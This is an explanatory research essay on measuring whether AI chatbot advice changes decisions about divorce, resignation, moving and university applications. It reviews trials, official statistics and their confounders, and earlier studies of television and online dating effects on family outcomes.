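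The task matters because advice can change a decision only if it tells people something they don't know or sways someone who is undecided. Patients know less about antibiotics than a medical chatbot does, and Levitt's volunteers were undecided. The donors needed no expertise, and the amount they named before the chat strongly predicted their final choice. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with a correct answer and tasks that were a matter of preference. If missing knowledge were the main factor, a precise enough experiment would have found a difference.

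People seem harder to influence when the stakes are higher. The coin had about three times as much effect on minor decisions as on important ones. The UK trial found no clear fall in advice-following as stakes rose, but Levitt's evidence is stronger on this point because it compares people who received opposite instructions about the same kind of decision. Effects measured on small choices in a laboratory may therefore overestimate the effect of advice on decisions like divorce or resignation. Stakes aren't the only factor, since the coin had more influence on breaking up than on quitting a job.

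Chance may also explain some of the disagreement, since Maier and colleagues had only about 150 people in each group, while the hospital trial had thousands of visits and a common outcome.

### What these trials miss

None of these experiments measured divorce, which is too rare for most trials to study directly. Researchers can measure more common steps toward it, such as consulting a lawyer or looking for a flat, but many people who take those steps don't divorce.

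Advice from one conversation may matter only after a later quarrel or job offer, which makes its effect harder to detect. Levitt followed people for six months, the longest follow-up of a life decision among these studies. A longer one would probably need official records.

A trial with one conversation could underestimate the influence of a chatbot that somebody uses every day. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version knew nothing about the person, one remembered earlier conversations, and one had information from a long questionnaire. As the days passed, people using each version felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent, and became more receptive to its advice.

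The increases were small, however, and everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the changing daily topics or answering the same questions repeatedly could explain some of the increases. After the first session, people using the two personalised versions were less receptive to the advice than those using the basic one. This seems to conflict with the UK trial, where personal details made people more likely to report following advice. But the version with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the instructions to personalise its replies may have caused the difference. The study measured attitudes and didn't check whether anyone changed a relationship.

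A trial on relationships should assign couples rather than individuals, and follow both partners. Levitt surveyed the person who tossed the coin and sometimes a friend, but a breakup also changes the other partner's life. That partner may resist the decision, or may be consulting a chatbot too. Their response could change the effect of the AI advice, as the doctor's attitude did for patients in the hospital trial.

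Trials can also get the national total wrong when people compete for the same jobs or places. If a chatbot persuades a nurse to leave one hospital for another, the nurse creates a vacancy at the first and fills one at the second. Somebody else may quit a job to take the vacant post, or fail to get the one the nurse took. A trial that compares individual nurses would miss these effects or count some of them in the comparison group.

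The hospital's two-stage randomisation could solve this. A researcher could randomly choose half of a set of towns, offer a career chatbot to a random half of the workers in those towns, and offer it to nobody in the other towns. Comparing the workers who weren't offered the chatbot in the first group of towns with workers in the second would show its effects on people who never used it, and comparing whole towns would give the total effect. The trial would need many towns, because each has its own economic ups and downs.

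### A trial on university applications

Choosing a university suits such experiments because many people do it at the same time, the outcome is known within weeks, and officials record it. *The Effect of Simulated College Admissions with AI Advice* (Chen, Jiang and Liu, 2026) is a registered trial with a planned sample of 900 students at three Chinese high schools. The students had received their scores in the Gaokao, the national entrance exam, but hadn't yet submitted their ranked lists of universities.

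In the Chinese system, being rejected by the first university on the list doesn't forfeit a student's later choices, so it is safe to put an ambitious one first. Many students are too cautious and end up at a less selective university than their scores would allow. The trial assigns them at random to three groups of about 300:

1. The control group receives an explanation of the system and takes a short quiz.
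2. The simulation group also plays six rounds of an application game and sees the result of each round.
3. The AI group plays the same game with a recommended list from an AI in each round.

The researchers predict that the AI group will do best and the control group worst. The main outcome is how selective a university each student gets into. Official admission records show this for everyone in the trial, including students who ignore the follow-up survey. The researchers can't obtain the lists students submit, so they rely on the survey alone to learn which universities students put first.

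The trial was due to finish on 31 August 2026. The registry entry dates from June and contains no results.

The comparison between the AI group and the simulation group will matter most, because they differ only in the AI's advice. But the researchers plan to rely mainly on a test for a steady improvement from the control group to the simulation group to the AI group. With three groups of equal size, the estimated improvement per step is half the difference between the AI group and the control group, so the test could give a positive result even if the game helped students and the AI added nothing.

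The direct comparison may be too imprecise to be conclusive. With 300 students per group, it can detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. In a pilot with 109 students, the whole game improved admissions by about 0.20 standard deviations, and the AI could easily add less than that.

The students also have other sources of AI advice. In June 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu introduced AI tools to help the 12.9 million people who took that year's exam apply to university, according to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026). If students in all three groups use these tools, that may dilute the measured effect. The hospital trial had less of this problem because few of its mostly rural patients were likely to be using AI already.

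The advice in the trial is also about a game, and every student in the AI group sees the same recommendations. A more realistic test would let students ask the AI about their own scores and preferences before submitting their real lists.

The AI group could benefit clearly even if AI advice didn't improve admissions across the country. Selective universities have a limited number of places, so a student who gets one because of better advice usually takes it from somebody else. If every applicant received equally good advice, these universities might admit different students, but they would still admit about the same number.

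## Divorce, job-change and moving statistics, and what else moves them

Official statistics cover almost everybody, which no trial can do, but they don't record whom people asked for advice before deciding. They are also slow to appear, and they change for many reasons unrelated to AI.

### Divorces

The United States has two divorce series. One is a count that state authorities send to the CDC. It includes annulments but omits California, Hawaii, Indiana, Minnesota and New Mexico. Which states are missing varies by year. Louisiana, for example, was absent from 2004 to 2012, according to the Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality. Researchers comparing several years should therefore include only states that reported every year. They can't use the count to find out which kinds of couple divorced, because the federal government stopped collecting detailed data in January 1996, according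 to the CDC's *Marriages and Divorces*.

The other series comes from the American Community Survey, which asks people in every state whether they divorced in the past 12 months. Interviews take place throughout the year, so the 2025 survey covers divorces from early 2024 to the end of 2025. If the divorce rate had jumped on 1 January 2025 and stayed at the new level, the 2025 figure would have risen by only about half as much. The series also has a gap shortly before ChatGPT's release. Westrick-Payne notes that the Census Bureau never published the standard results for 2020 because the pandemic disrupted the survey.

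According to Jennings, the latest CDC divorce figures in October 2026 were for 2024, when there were 2.3 divorces per 1,000 people. The Census Bureau publishes its survey data sooner. The press kit for its *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) dates from late October 2026, ten months after the end of the year they cover.

The delay between deciding to separate and getting divorced can be much longer. For Australian couples who divorced in 2025, the median time from wedding to separation was 9.4 years, and from wedding to divorce 13.4 years, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Marriages and Divorces, Australia*. The difference between the medians is only a rough guide to the typical gap, but it suggests about four years. Part of the gap is a legal requirement to live apart for 12 months, described in Justice Family Lawyers' *Divorce rate in Australia*.

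Many of the couples who divorced in 2025 had therefore separated in about 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots can't have caused those separations, although they may have prompted some couples to finish the legal process. So AI advice about whether to leave a partner is unlikely to explain much of that year's 4.1% rise in Australian divorces.

The minimum waiting period for a divorce in the United States varies by state, and is six months in California and 60 days in Texas. Couples may also live apart for years before either files.

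Breakups of unmarried couples don't appear in either series. More than three quarters of Americans aged 38 to 43 have lived with a partner they weren't married to, according to Pew Research Center figures that Jennings cites. Americans also marry late, with a median age at first marriage in 2026 of 30.5 for men and 28.6 for women (McFall, 2026, *American family life has changed dramatically in 50 years*). A 25-year-old who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner is therefore usually asking about a relationship that no register contains. AI advice could end many such relationships without adding to divorces, and could even lower the divorce rate some years later if some of those couples would otherwise have married and then divorced.

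### Quits and layoffs

Figures on resignations appear much sooner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month and publishes the results about a month later. It divides departures into three groups, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) defines:

- Quits are generally departures that the employee chose. There were 3.4 million in September 2026.
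- Layoffs and discharges are departures that the employer chose. There were 1.6 million.
- Other separations include retirements, deaths, disability and transfers within the same firm. There were 313,000.

A study of advice about leaving a job should use quits rather than total departures. In September 2026, quits rose while the total barely changed. Quits still don't match the decision exactly. They may include people who resign because a manager has hinted at dismissal, and they exclude people who retire early on a chatbot's advice.

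Many quits are not life decisions either. A student leaving a summer job in a bar adds as much to the total as a surgeon leaving a hospital. Hotels, restaurants and bars accounted for 197,000 of the additional quits in September, roughly half the increase. The published figures divide quits by industry and size of employer but not by the worker's age or reason for leaving, so a researcher can't tell which quits were life decisions.

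The bureau planned to publish state figures once a year instead of monthly after December 2025, according to Wichita Liberty's *State Job Openings and Labor Turnover*. Annual figures would make it harder to tell when any difference appeared between states where AI use spread quickly and states where it spread slowly.

### Moves

Two Census Bureau surveys of how many Americans move produce very different figures. Interviewers for the Current Population Survey ask people between February and April whether they lived somewhere else a year earlier. The share who had moved was 8.4% in 2021, according to the Census Bureau's *Pandemic Did Not Disrupt Decline in Rate of People Moving* (2022), and 8.7% in 2022, according to NewsNation's *Americans moving at lowest rate in decades*. Other Census data, which GlobeSt.com analysed in *Household mobility reaches record low in 2024* (2025), put the share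 at just under 13% in 2021 and 11.8% in 2024.

Comparing the 2022 figure from one series with the 2024 figure from the other would suggest that moving rose by more than a third after ChatGPT's release, when it actually fell. Press reports can encourage this mistake. Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025) describes a rate of 11% in 2024 as the lowest since 1948, but the series that goes back to 1948 had already fallen to 8.4% in 2021.

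Neither measure records every move. Someone who moves three times in a year counts once, and someone who moves away and returns to the same home within the year doesn't count at all. If a chatbot persuaded someone to try living in another city and they came back after eight months, the survey could miss both moves.

### Why a break after ChatGPT's release proves little

Most of these rates are lower than they were before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022:

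| Series | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| US divorces per 1,000 married people | about 19 (2008) | about 13 (2024) |
| Australian divorces per 1,000 people | 2.4 (2022) | 2.2 (2025) |
| US quits per month, as a share of jobs | about 3% (early 2022) | 2.1% (October 2026) |
| US job openings rate | 7.5% (March 2022) | 4.6% (October 2026) |
| Americans who moved in the past year | 14.0% (2018) | 11.8% (2024) |

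American divorce and moving rates had been falling for years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin 2026) shows that the job openings rate peaked eight months before the release. Mortgage rates roughly doubled during 2022, which made moving more expensive for many homeowners. Declines in divorce, job changes and moving after the release therefore aren't evidence that chatbots persuade people to stay where they are, though a researcher who simply compared the years before and after it would attribute them to AI.

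AI advice would also probably not cause a sudden break in these statistics, because people took up chatbots gradually and many decisions take years to complete. Suppose that AI advice causes 1,000 additional separations in 2023, that this number grows by 1,000 a year, and that a quarter of the couples who separate in a given year divorce in each of the next four years. There would then be 250 additional divorces in 2024, 750 in 2025, 1,500 in 2026 and 2,500 in 2027.

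| Year | Additional separations | Additional divorces |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,000 | 250 |
| 2025 | 3,000 | 750 |
| 2026 | 4,000 | 1,500 |

By the end of 2026, the advice has caused 10,000 separations but only 2,500 divorces, and the divorce series has curved slightly upwards with no sudden jump. A sharp jump in early 2023 would fit a change in court procedure better than AI advice.

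### Changes in who is married

The divorce rate can change because the mix of married couples changes, even if no couple behaves differently. Suppose 2% of couples divorce each year during their first ten years of marriage and 1% do so after that. If the share of couples in their first ten years falls from 40% to 30% because fewer people are marrying, the overall rate falls from 1.4% to 1.3%. This 7% fall could hide a considerable rise caused by AI advice.

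Something like this has been happening in the United States. Jake Hays of the Pew Research Center told Jennings that married people are increasingly well educated, and that educated people tend to marry later and divorce less. The Washington Examiner's *Divorce rate reaches lowest point since peaking in 1980* quotes Cohen as saying "it appears certain" that divorce rates will keep falling for such reasons. If so, a flat divorce rate over the next few years would need as much explanation as a rise.

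To check for this, researchers can calculate divorce rates separately by age and length of marriage, then combine them using the same mix of couples for every year. In the example, neither group's rate would change, so the combined rate wouldn't either. The data exist. NCFMR, a research centre at Bowling Green State University, lists publications covering divorce by age and by length of marriage in *Divorce and Separation*.

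Rates by age can also reveal trends that run opposite to the overall rate. While the overall American rate was falling, divorces among older women rose from 3.9 per 1,000 in 1990 to 10.3, according to the Washington Examiner. The average age at divorce is less useful. It has risen in Australia largely because people marry later and more long marriages end, according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies. A further rise therefore wouldn't show that chatbots were persuading older people to divorce.

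### Courts and housing

Courts can change the number of divorces granted in a year by working faster or slower. Australian courts granted 56,244 divorces in 2021 and 49,241 in 2022. The Australian Bureau of Statistics warns that administrative changes partly explain the high 2021 figure, and treats it as a break in the series. Divorces in 2025 were an eighth lower than in 2021 but 4% higher than in 2024, so using 2021 as the pre-ChatGPT baseline could make chatbots appear to prevent divorces, while starting from 2024 could make them appear to cause more.

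The best check is to use the date couples separated or applied for divorce, rather than the date the court granted it. When a court clears a backlog, divorces rise but separations don't. If AI advice were leading people to leave their partners, separations should rise well before divorces do.

Housing costs can delay a divorce or prevent a move. A couple who can't afford two homes may keep living together after their relationship ends, which Justice Family Lawyers say delays the divorce paperwork. Only 11.2% of American households moved in 2024, the lowest share in the nearly 20-year history of the survey that Harvard researchers used, according to Real Estate News' *Only about 1 in 10 households moved in 2024, study finds* (2026). Most renters and most owners stayed where they were. Chatbots might have encouraged people to move who then couldn't afford to.

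Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people in the same housing market who use AI different amounts. For example, they could compare two groups of Denver renters with similar ages and incomes, one of which asks chatbots for advice much more often. Rents affect both groups, so something else must explain a difference in how often they move. That could still be something other than AI advice, since people who are curious about new technology may also be more willing to try a new city.

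### The job market, AI layoffs and fear of them

People quit more when they expect to find another job. Quits rose by 375,000 between September 2025 and September 2026, about 14 times the monthly effect in the earlier quitting example. Chatbot use was growing at the time, but so were job openings. The job openings rate rose from 4.0% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026, according to Irwin.

Even after this rise, weak hiring discouraged people from quitting. The hiring rate in autumn 2026 was about the same as in 2012 and 2013, according to Marketplace's *Quits ticked up, but economists say it’s still a terrible time* (2026). If chatbots were advising more people to resign, this could hide the effect. Comparing heavy and light chatbot users in the same occupation and region would also help, because both groups face the same shortage of jobs.

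AI also changes the job market, and this effect is harder to separate from the effect of advice. A translator whose employer announces that AI will do most of the firm's translation might ask a chatbot whether to leave, and then resign. The announcement may have caused both the question and the resignation. An equally worried colleague may keep a steady job for as long as possible, so fear of AI can lower the number of quits as well as raise it.

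It can help to check a negative-control outcome, which is one that AI advice shouldn't affect but the suspected confounder should. Layoffs are a good choice here. A chatbot that encourages somebody to resign has no obvious way to make their employer lay them off, but an employer replacing staff with AI may well do so. Suppose people who ask chatbots about their careers resign 20% more often than similar colleagues. If they are also laid off 20% more often, they probably work in less secure jobs, and the researcher shouldn't attribute the resignations to advice. If their layoff rate is normal, job insecurity is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one because some people resign before the layoffs begin.

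### Easier paperwork

If AI makes divorce paperwork cheaper, the average time between separation and divorce should fall if couples file sooner, or rise if couples who separated long ago finally file. AI advice to leave a partner would instead mainly increase the number of separations.

In Australia, the difference between the two median durations rose from 3.8 years in 2021 to 4.0 years in 2025 and stayed within that range in the years between, so there is no clear sign that easier paperwork has changed the timing of divorces. But the two effects could cancel out, and medians would miss a change that affected only a small share of couples.

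### Troubled people are likelier to ask

Court backlogs and recessions affect people whether or not they use AI. Differences in who chooses to use AI, by contrast, can create a large gap between users and non-users even when the rates for the whole population haven't changed.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 married couples are unhappy. Within a year, 10% of the unhappy couples and 0.5% of the others divorce, whatever advice they get. Half of the unhappy couples ask a chatbot about their marriage, but only 2% of the others do.

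| | Couples | Expected divorces | Divorce rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a chatbot | 680 | 51 | 7.5% |
| Didn't ask | 9,320 | 94 | 1.0% |

The couples who asked are more than seven times as likely to divorce, although the advice had no effect. Comparing unhappy couples only with other unhappy couples would remove the difference in this example. But real couples who give their marriage the same low rating in a survey can still differ in how close they are to divorce, and those already thinking about lawyers are probably more likely to consult a chatbot.

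Comparing heavy and light users doesn't show whether the advice led to divorces either. If people who ask an AI about their marriage every day divorce more often than people who ask once, the extra advice may have influenced them, or their marriages may already have been in more trouble.

The order of events provides a stronger check. If a woman signed a lease on a flat in March and first asked a chatbot about her marriage in April, the chatbot didn't cause her to leave. A researcher with dated records can remove such cases, then check whether the remaining people's behaviour had already begun to change before they first asked. They might have been seeing a doctor about stress more often, or moving money into a separate account. If those signs had been increasing for six months before the first conversation, the person was probably already heading towards separation.

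If no such signs appear, the case for an effect is stronger but not conclusive, because records of earlier behaviour can't rule out a sudden cause, such as discovering an affair.

### Why linked records are stronger than totals

Most of these checks require information about individuals. From national totals, a researcher can tell that more people used AI and that the number of resignations changed, but not whether the people who resigned had used AI. Regional totals have the same weakness. AI use and divorce could both rise in a city because young professionals start using chatbots while more of their older neighbours divorce.

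Linking each person's AI use to official records of divorces, job changes and moves lets researchers compare users with non-users living through the same recession, and follow the same people from before they had access to AI. It also keeps the many people who never asked for advice from diluting the measured effect.

A dispute about young workers shows how much linking records can change a conclusion. After 2022, employment of early-career workers in the United States fell in occupations exposed to AI, which suggested that AI was replacing them. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found a similar decline in Denmark. But their linked records also showed which workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots, and employment of young workers hadn't fallen any more there than elsewhere, which contradicted the theory that firms adopting AI were cutting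 entry-level jobs. This comparison can't rule out an effect that hit all workplaces equally.

### The Danish study

Humlum and Vestergaard's design is the nearest existing model for a study of AI advice using official records. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose 11 occupations in which chatbots could save time, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers.
2. Working with Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2023, and again invited 115,000 in late 2024. The invitations went to the digital mailbox that every Dane has. Each round produced about 25,000 complete responses.
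3. The survey asked whether people used AI chatbots at work, how often, and whether their employer encouraged it.
4. The researchers matched the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, using identity numbers with the identifying details removed.
5. They compared how these outcomes changed for users and non-users after November 2022, a difference-in-differences design, and checked whether the two groups had been following similar paths before then.

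About four in five people invited didn't complete the survey, so those who did might have been unusual. The researchers compared them with the wider workforce on age, earnings, wealth and other characteristics. They also randomly varied the reward for taking part to test whether people who needed more persuading gave different results. Neither check suggested a serious problem.

Using a chatbot had no detectable effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. There was also no detectable effect among people who used chatbots daily or among those who said the tools made them much more productive, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

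Workers who choose to use chatbots may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also used differences between employers' policies, which are less likely than a worker's own choice to depend on that worker's career plans. About 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work when their employer did nothing to promote it, compared with 76% when the employer encouraged it but provided no tools or training. Using these differences did not change the researchers' conclusions.

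These results don't rule out an effect of AI advice on careers. The survey covered using chatbots to do a job, not to decide whether to leave it. Somebody could also resign on a chatbot's advice and take a new job with the same pay and hours, which would leave both averages unchanged.

### Why the occupational switching isn't evidence about advice

One result that looks closer to a life decision is that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, the difference was equivalent to about four more in every 100 users having moved full-time into their current occupation. Moves into IT support and office work were the most common, and the earnings of people who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers.

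Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give newcomers access to expertise they would otherwise lack. That is a more likely explanation for these career changes than AI persuading people to make them. For example, an office worker who can ask a chatbot how to fix a network fault may be able to take a job in IT support without formal training. AI would then have made the new career possible, whether or not the worker also asked it for career advice.

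Changing occupation could also have led people to use chatbots. The main survey took place in late 2024, after many of the changes of occupation. Somebody who had just joined an IT support team might have started using a chatbot because the new job called for it. Ambitious people may also be more willing to try new tools and to change occupation. A change of occupation isn't necessarily a resignation, because people can change roles without leaving their employer.

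Researchers studying advice would have to ask people who had considered leaving their job whether they consulted a chatbot about it, and when. They could then check the employment records for a change of employer after that date.

The same approach could work for divorce, since Denmark also registers marriages and divorces, but it would need a much larger survey. Even if all 25,000 respondents were married, few would have asked a chatbot about separating at the rates assumed in the earlier divorce example. A 10% increase in divorces among those few would be too small to distinguish from chance.

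## How television and online dating were shown to change family decisions

Economists have linked television and online dating to changes in marriage, divorce and births without knowing what any couple watched or which sites they used. They compared places where a new medium arrived early or had many users with places where it arrived late or had few. The same approach could work for AI advice, but it assumes that the places would have followed parallel trends without the new medium. That assumption seems to have failed in one of the best-known studies.

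### Soap operas and separation in Brazil

The television network Rede Globo had a virtual monopoly on soap operas in Brazil, and its signal reached some parts of the country years before others. Chong and La Ferrara (2009), in *Television and Divorce*, used these differences in timing as follows:

1. They established when each area began to receive Globo.
2. They used the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991 to find the share of women in each area who were separated or divorced.
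3. They compared how that share changed in areas that gained the signal with how it changed in areas that hadn't yet received it.
4. They adjusted for other changes in each area, and for factors that might have influenced where Globo chose to expand.

This is a difference-in-differences design with many start dates instead of one, which makes it harder to mistake the effect of another event for an effect of Globo. The other event's effect would have to spread across the country in roughly the same order as Globo's signal. Brazil's legalisation of divorce in 1977, for example, applied everywhere at once.

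The share of women who were separated or divorced rose after the television signal arrived. It rose more in small areas, where the signal reached a larger share of the population, as would be expected if television were the cause. But the effect was small. Chong told the Inter-American Development Bank that the divorce rate rose by an average of 0.1 percentage points when a soap opera's leading female character was divorced or unmarried, and called the evidence "suggestive".

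A census counts women who are separated or divorced on a given day, so the share could also rise because fewer remarried or more were willing to admit to a separation. Having only three censuses also makes it hard to test for parallel trends. If an area received Globo in the 1970s, only the 1970 census came before the signal, so these data can't show whether separations there were already rising faster than elsewhere.

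La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used the same differences in timing to study births. Globo's soap operas portrayed small families, and women in areas with the signal had fewer children. To check that the soap operas mattered, and not just television in general, the researchers looked at baby names. In areas with the signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular names included the name of a character from a soap opera shown that year, compared with 8.5% in areas without it.

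AI advice might leave similar traces. ChatGPT recommended the small town of Uzès to Julie Neis, who wanted to emigrate. If a chatbot tends to recommend the same few small towns to people who want to emigrate, an unusual rise in foreign arrivals in those towns would be better evidence of its influence than an overall rise in emigration.

### A reality show and teenage births

In June 2009, MTV launched *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about teenage mothers. It aired across the United States at the same time, so Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, compared places by the size of the show's audience.

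They couldn't simply compare towns where the show was popular with towns where it wasn't, because teenagers who choose to watch a show about teenage mothers may already have different attitudes to pregnancy. Instead they predicted the show's audience from MTV's audience in the year before it began. MTV's earlier audience is an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects exposure but has no other connection with changes in the outcome. In simplified form, their comparison is

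ln B = m + q + θ × V × P

- B is the teenage birth rate in a local television market, by the quarter in which the babies were conceived.
- m is the market's usual level, and q is the change across the whole country in that quarter.
- V is MTV's rating in that market in the year before the show, where one point is 1% of people aged 12 to 24.
- P is 0 before the show began and 1 afterwards.
- θ is the additional change in births for each point of V.

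The data covered 205 television markets over 18 quarters before the show and six after it. Births fell by an additional 3.6% for each point of MTV's earlier rating. Each point also predicted about 1.5 rating points for the new show, so births fell by 3.6 ÷ 1.5, or 2.4%, for each point of the show's own rating. This is the same calculation as dividing the effect of an offer in a trial by the share of people who take it up.

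Kearney and Levine concluded that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3%, about a quarter of the total fall over those 18 months. Their first estimate was 5.7%, according to Medical Xpress (2014), which also mentions concerns that the series would glamorise teenage pregnancy. So people disagreed about which way the show would influence teenagers, even though anyone could watch it.

### How the assumption failed

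The 4.3% is the effect of the show only if, without it, births would have fallen at the same rate in markets with large and small MTV audiences. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, found strong evidence that the rates would have differed.

One reason is that birth rates were falling at different speeds in different ethnic groups. Between 2005 and 2010, teenage births fell by an average of 1.9% a year among non-Hispanic white Americans, 2.9% among non-Hispanic black Americans and 6.3% among Hispanic Americans. MTV's audience was larger where more black and Hispanic people lived. In the quarter of markets with the smallest MTV audiences, 7.6% of women and girls were black and 11.1% were Hispanic, compared with 20.3% and 18.1% in the quarter with the largest.

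If each ethnic group's births had fallen at its national rate, births would have fallen by roughly 2.5% a year in the markets with the smallest audiences and 2.9% in those with the largest. The midpoints of the periods before and after the launch are three years apart, so a gap of more than 1% would have opened up even without MTV's show. Kearney and Levine's adjustment for ethnic composition allowed for different levels of births but not different trends. When Jaeger and colleagues let the trends vary with each market's 2005 ethnic composition and unemployment rate, the estimated effect shrank to about a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant.

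They also tried placebo dates, pretending that the show had started earlier and using only data from before it really did. A valid method should find no effect. All 11 false dates produced a fall in births, and nine of the falls were significant by a loose standard (a 10% risk of a false alarm). The 11 tests share much of the same data, so they count as far fewer than 11 separate pieces of evidence, and none would pass a strict correction for multiple testing. But two of the false dates have no overlap in the periods that follow them, and their results look much like the real one:

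| Start date used | Had the show begun? | Change in births per point of the show's rating |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | No | −1.6% |
| January 2007 | No | −2.2% |
| July 2009 | Yes | −2.4% |

This is how a failure of parallel trends usually appears. If two groups were already diverging, there will seem to be an effect at almost any date the researcher picks, whereas a real effect begins when exposure begins.

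Another test is to estimate the gap between high- and low-audience markets in each quarter before the launch. If trends are parallel, the gap should change only by chance. The changes were small enough to be due to chance with data starting in 2005 but not with data starting in 2003, and with data starting in 2001 the evidence against parallel trends was very strong.

### The reply

Kearney and Levine (2016) had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*. They noted that the critics had reproduced all their results, and argued that 18 quarters was a sensible period for comparison because going further back brings in unrelated changes. They accepted that the method finds a false effect between 2002 and 2007, but the gap between markets changed smoothly in those years, while in 2009 they saw a sudden drop just as the show began. Allowing each market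 its own curved trend reduced their estimate from 2.4% to 1.6% per ratings point, but it remained significant.

They also ran their own placebo test, using data from 2005 onwards and treating the show as if it had started in January 2008. The estimate was a fall of 1.3% per point of MTV's earlier rating, which was not significant. This is weak support for parallel trends, because the 95% confidence interval, from a fall of 4.6% to a rise of 2.0%, includes the 3.6% fall that they attribute to the show. The test could easily have missed a false effect of that size.

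The reply's objection to the choice of years is fair, because a researcher who tries enough periods will eventually find one in which the effect disappears. But the reply doesn't address the ethnic differences in trends, and accounting for those removes most of the effect within Kearney and Levine's own period. The critics have the stronger case, though they accept that the show may have had some effect.

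Even passing every test on earlier years wouldn't have proved that the show reduced births. The show began during a deep recession, which may have reduced births more in some communities than in others. Tests on earlier years may not detect a shock that arrives at the same time as the exposure.

### Online dating

People took up online dating gradually, much as they have taken up chatbots, so Ershov and colleagues had no single start date to work with. They measured how much people used it in each US county:

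1. For 2002 to 2013, they took visits to dating websites from the browsing records of 45,000 to 100,000 households a year. For 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2020 and 2021, they counted how often members of two smartphone panels opened dating apps.
2. They collected the numbers of marriages and divorces in each county from state records.
3. They predicted each county's use of online dating mainly from its use in counties 20 to 100 km away.
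4. They compared predicted use in one year with marriages and divorces in the next, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national changes.

The third step relies on the fact that a dating service becomes more useful as more people nearby join, so growth in one county attracts users in the next. The team used figures from other counties because a county's own figures would be misleading, since a change such as a rise in unemployment can affect both dating and marriage. They left out the closest counties, which are the most likely to share local shocks.

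In the website period, a 1% increase in use raised divorces by 0.50% and had no clear effect on marriages. In the app period, a 1% increase lowered marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%. If dating platforms encouraged infidelity, as critics had claimed, divorces would probably have risen in both periods.

Ershov and colleagues suggest that websites gave unhappily married people a better chance of finding somebody else. The rise in divorces came mainly from use by people over 35, who were more likely to be married already. They suggest that apps offered so many possible partners that users kept looking instead of settling down. Fewer marriages led to fewer divorces, and the couples who did marry may have been better matched.

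The timing makes the explanation for apps doubtful. The study links app use in one year to divorces in the next, but most couples who divorce have been married for much longer than a year, so a marriage that didn't happen in 2018 would rarely have ended in divorce by 2019. The researchers chose the one-year gap based on evidence about how long couples take to marry, not how long they take to divorce.

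Another reason for caution is that the team found no significant relationship between online dating and either marriage or divorce without the prediction from neighbouring counties. The effects estimated with that prediction also seem too large. A 20% rise in use, which is quite possible while a technology is spreading, would imply nearly 10% more divorces in the website period. Neighbouring counties were also a weak predictor. By the strictest measure the team reports, the F-statistic was 3.1 for website divorces and 2.2 for app divorces. Researchers usually want at least 10, because a weak predictor can greatly magnify any remaining confounding.

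As a check, the team replaced the neighbouring counties with random ones, and the effects disappeared. But this doesn't rule out regional causes, such as the closure of a large employer, which could affect dating and divorce across a whole group of counties. Robert VerBruggen also raises this problem in the Institute for Family Studies' *Online Dating is Mainstream*. A more demanding test would be whether the later growth of online dating correlates with changes in divorce from before dating sites existed.

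To avoid the problem of regional causes, Buyukeren, Makarin and Xiong compared fraternity and sorority members with other students before and after the launch of Tinder, a dating app that first promoted itself through those groups. Their paper, *The Causal Effects of Online Dating Apps*, used more than 1.1 million survey responses. According to a summary in *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026), Tinder increased casual sex but did not affect the formation of long-term relationships.

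Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use terrain to estimate how mobile coverage affected teenage births, because hills and mountains make broadband and mobile networks harder to build. They estimate that an additional 10 percentage points of 4G coverage increased the fall in teenage birth rates between 2003 and 2018 by 9.8 percentage points. Terrain predicted coverage well, with an F-statistic of 82. However, a mobile network changes almost everything people do online, so this design can't isolate the effect of any one use, such as dating or asking for advice.

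### Which conditions AI advice meets

Four things made these studies possible, although the online dating study had only two of them.

| | Soap operas | *16 and Pregnant* | Online dating | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did exposure vary by place? | Yes, with the signal | Yes, with viewing habits | Yes, with local use | Partly |
| Were the start dates known? | Yes, for each area | Yes, June 2009 | No | Yes for releases, no for take-up |
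| Did the content have one direction? | Yes | Yes, but people disagreed about which | No | Only on some questions |
| How long was the follow-up? | Up to two decades | 18 months | One year after use, over two decades | Four years since ChatGPT's release |

Although OpenAI released ChatGPT across the United States at once, as MTV did with its show, AI use varies from place to place. A researcher might compare divorce rates in cities with many graduates, who probably took up chatbots sooner, with rates in cities that have few. But divorce also varies with education, so the two groups' rates may have been diverging for years before ChatGPT. Repeating the comparison with false start dates, such as 2012 and 2016, would help reveal any earlier divergence. Bans, outages and uneven access to AI can provide better comparisons.

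Measuring local use also depends on companies' cooperation. Tinder and Bumble disappeared from one of the smartphone panels in 2019, and Ershov and colleagues had to switch to another. Researchers who rely on a single source of chatbot data could lose it in the same way.

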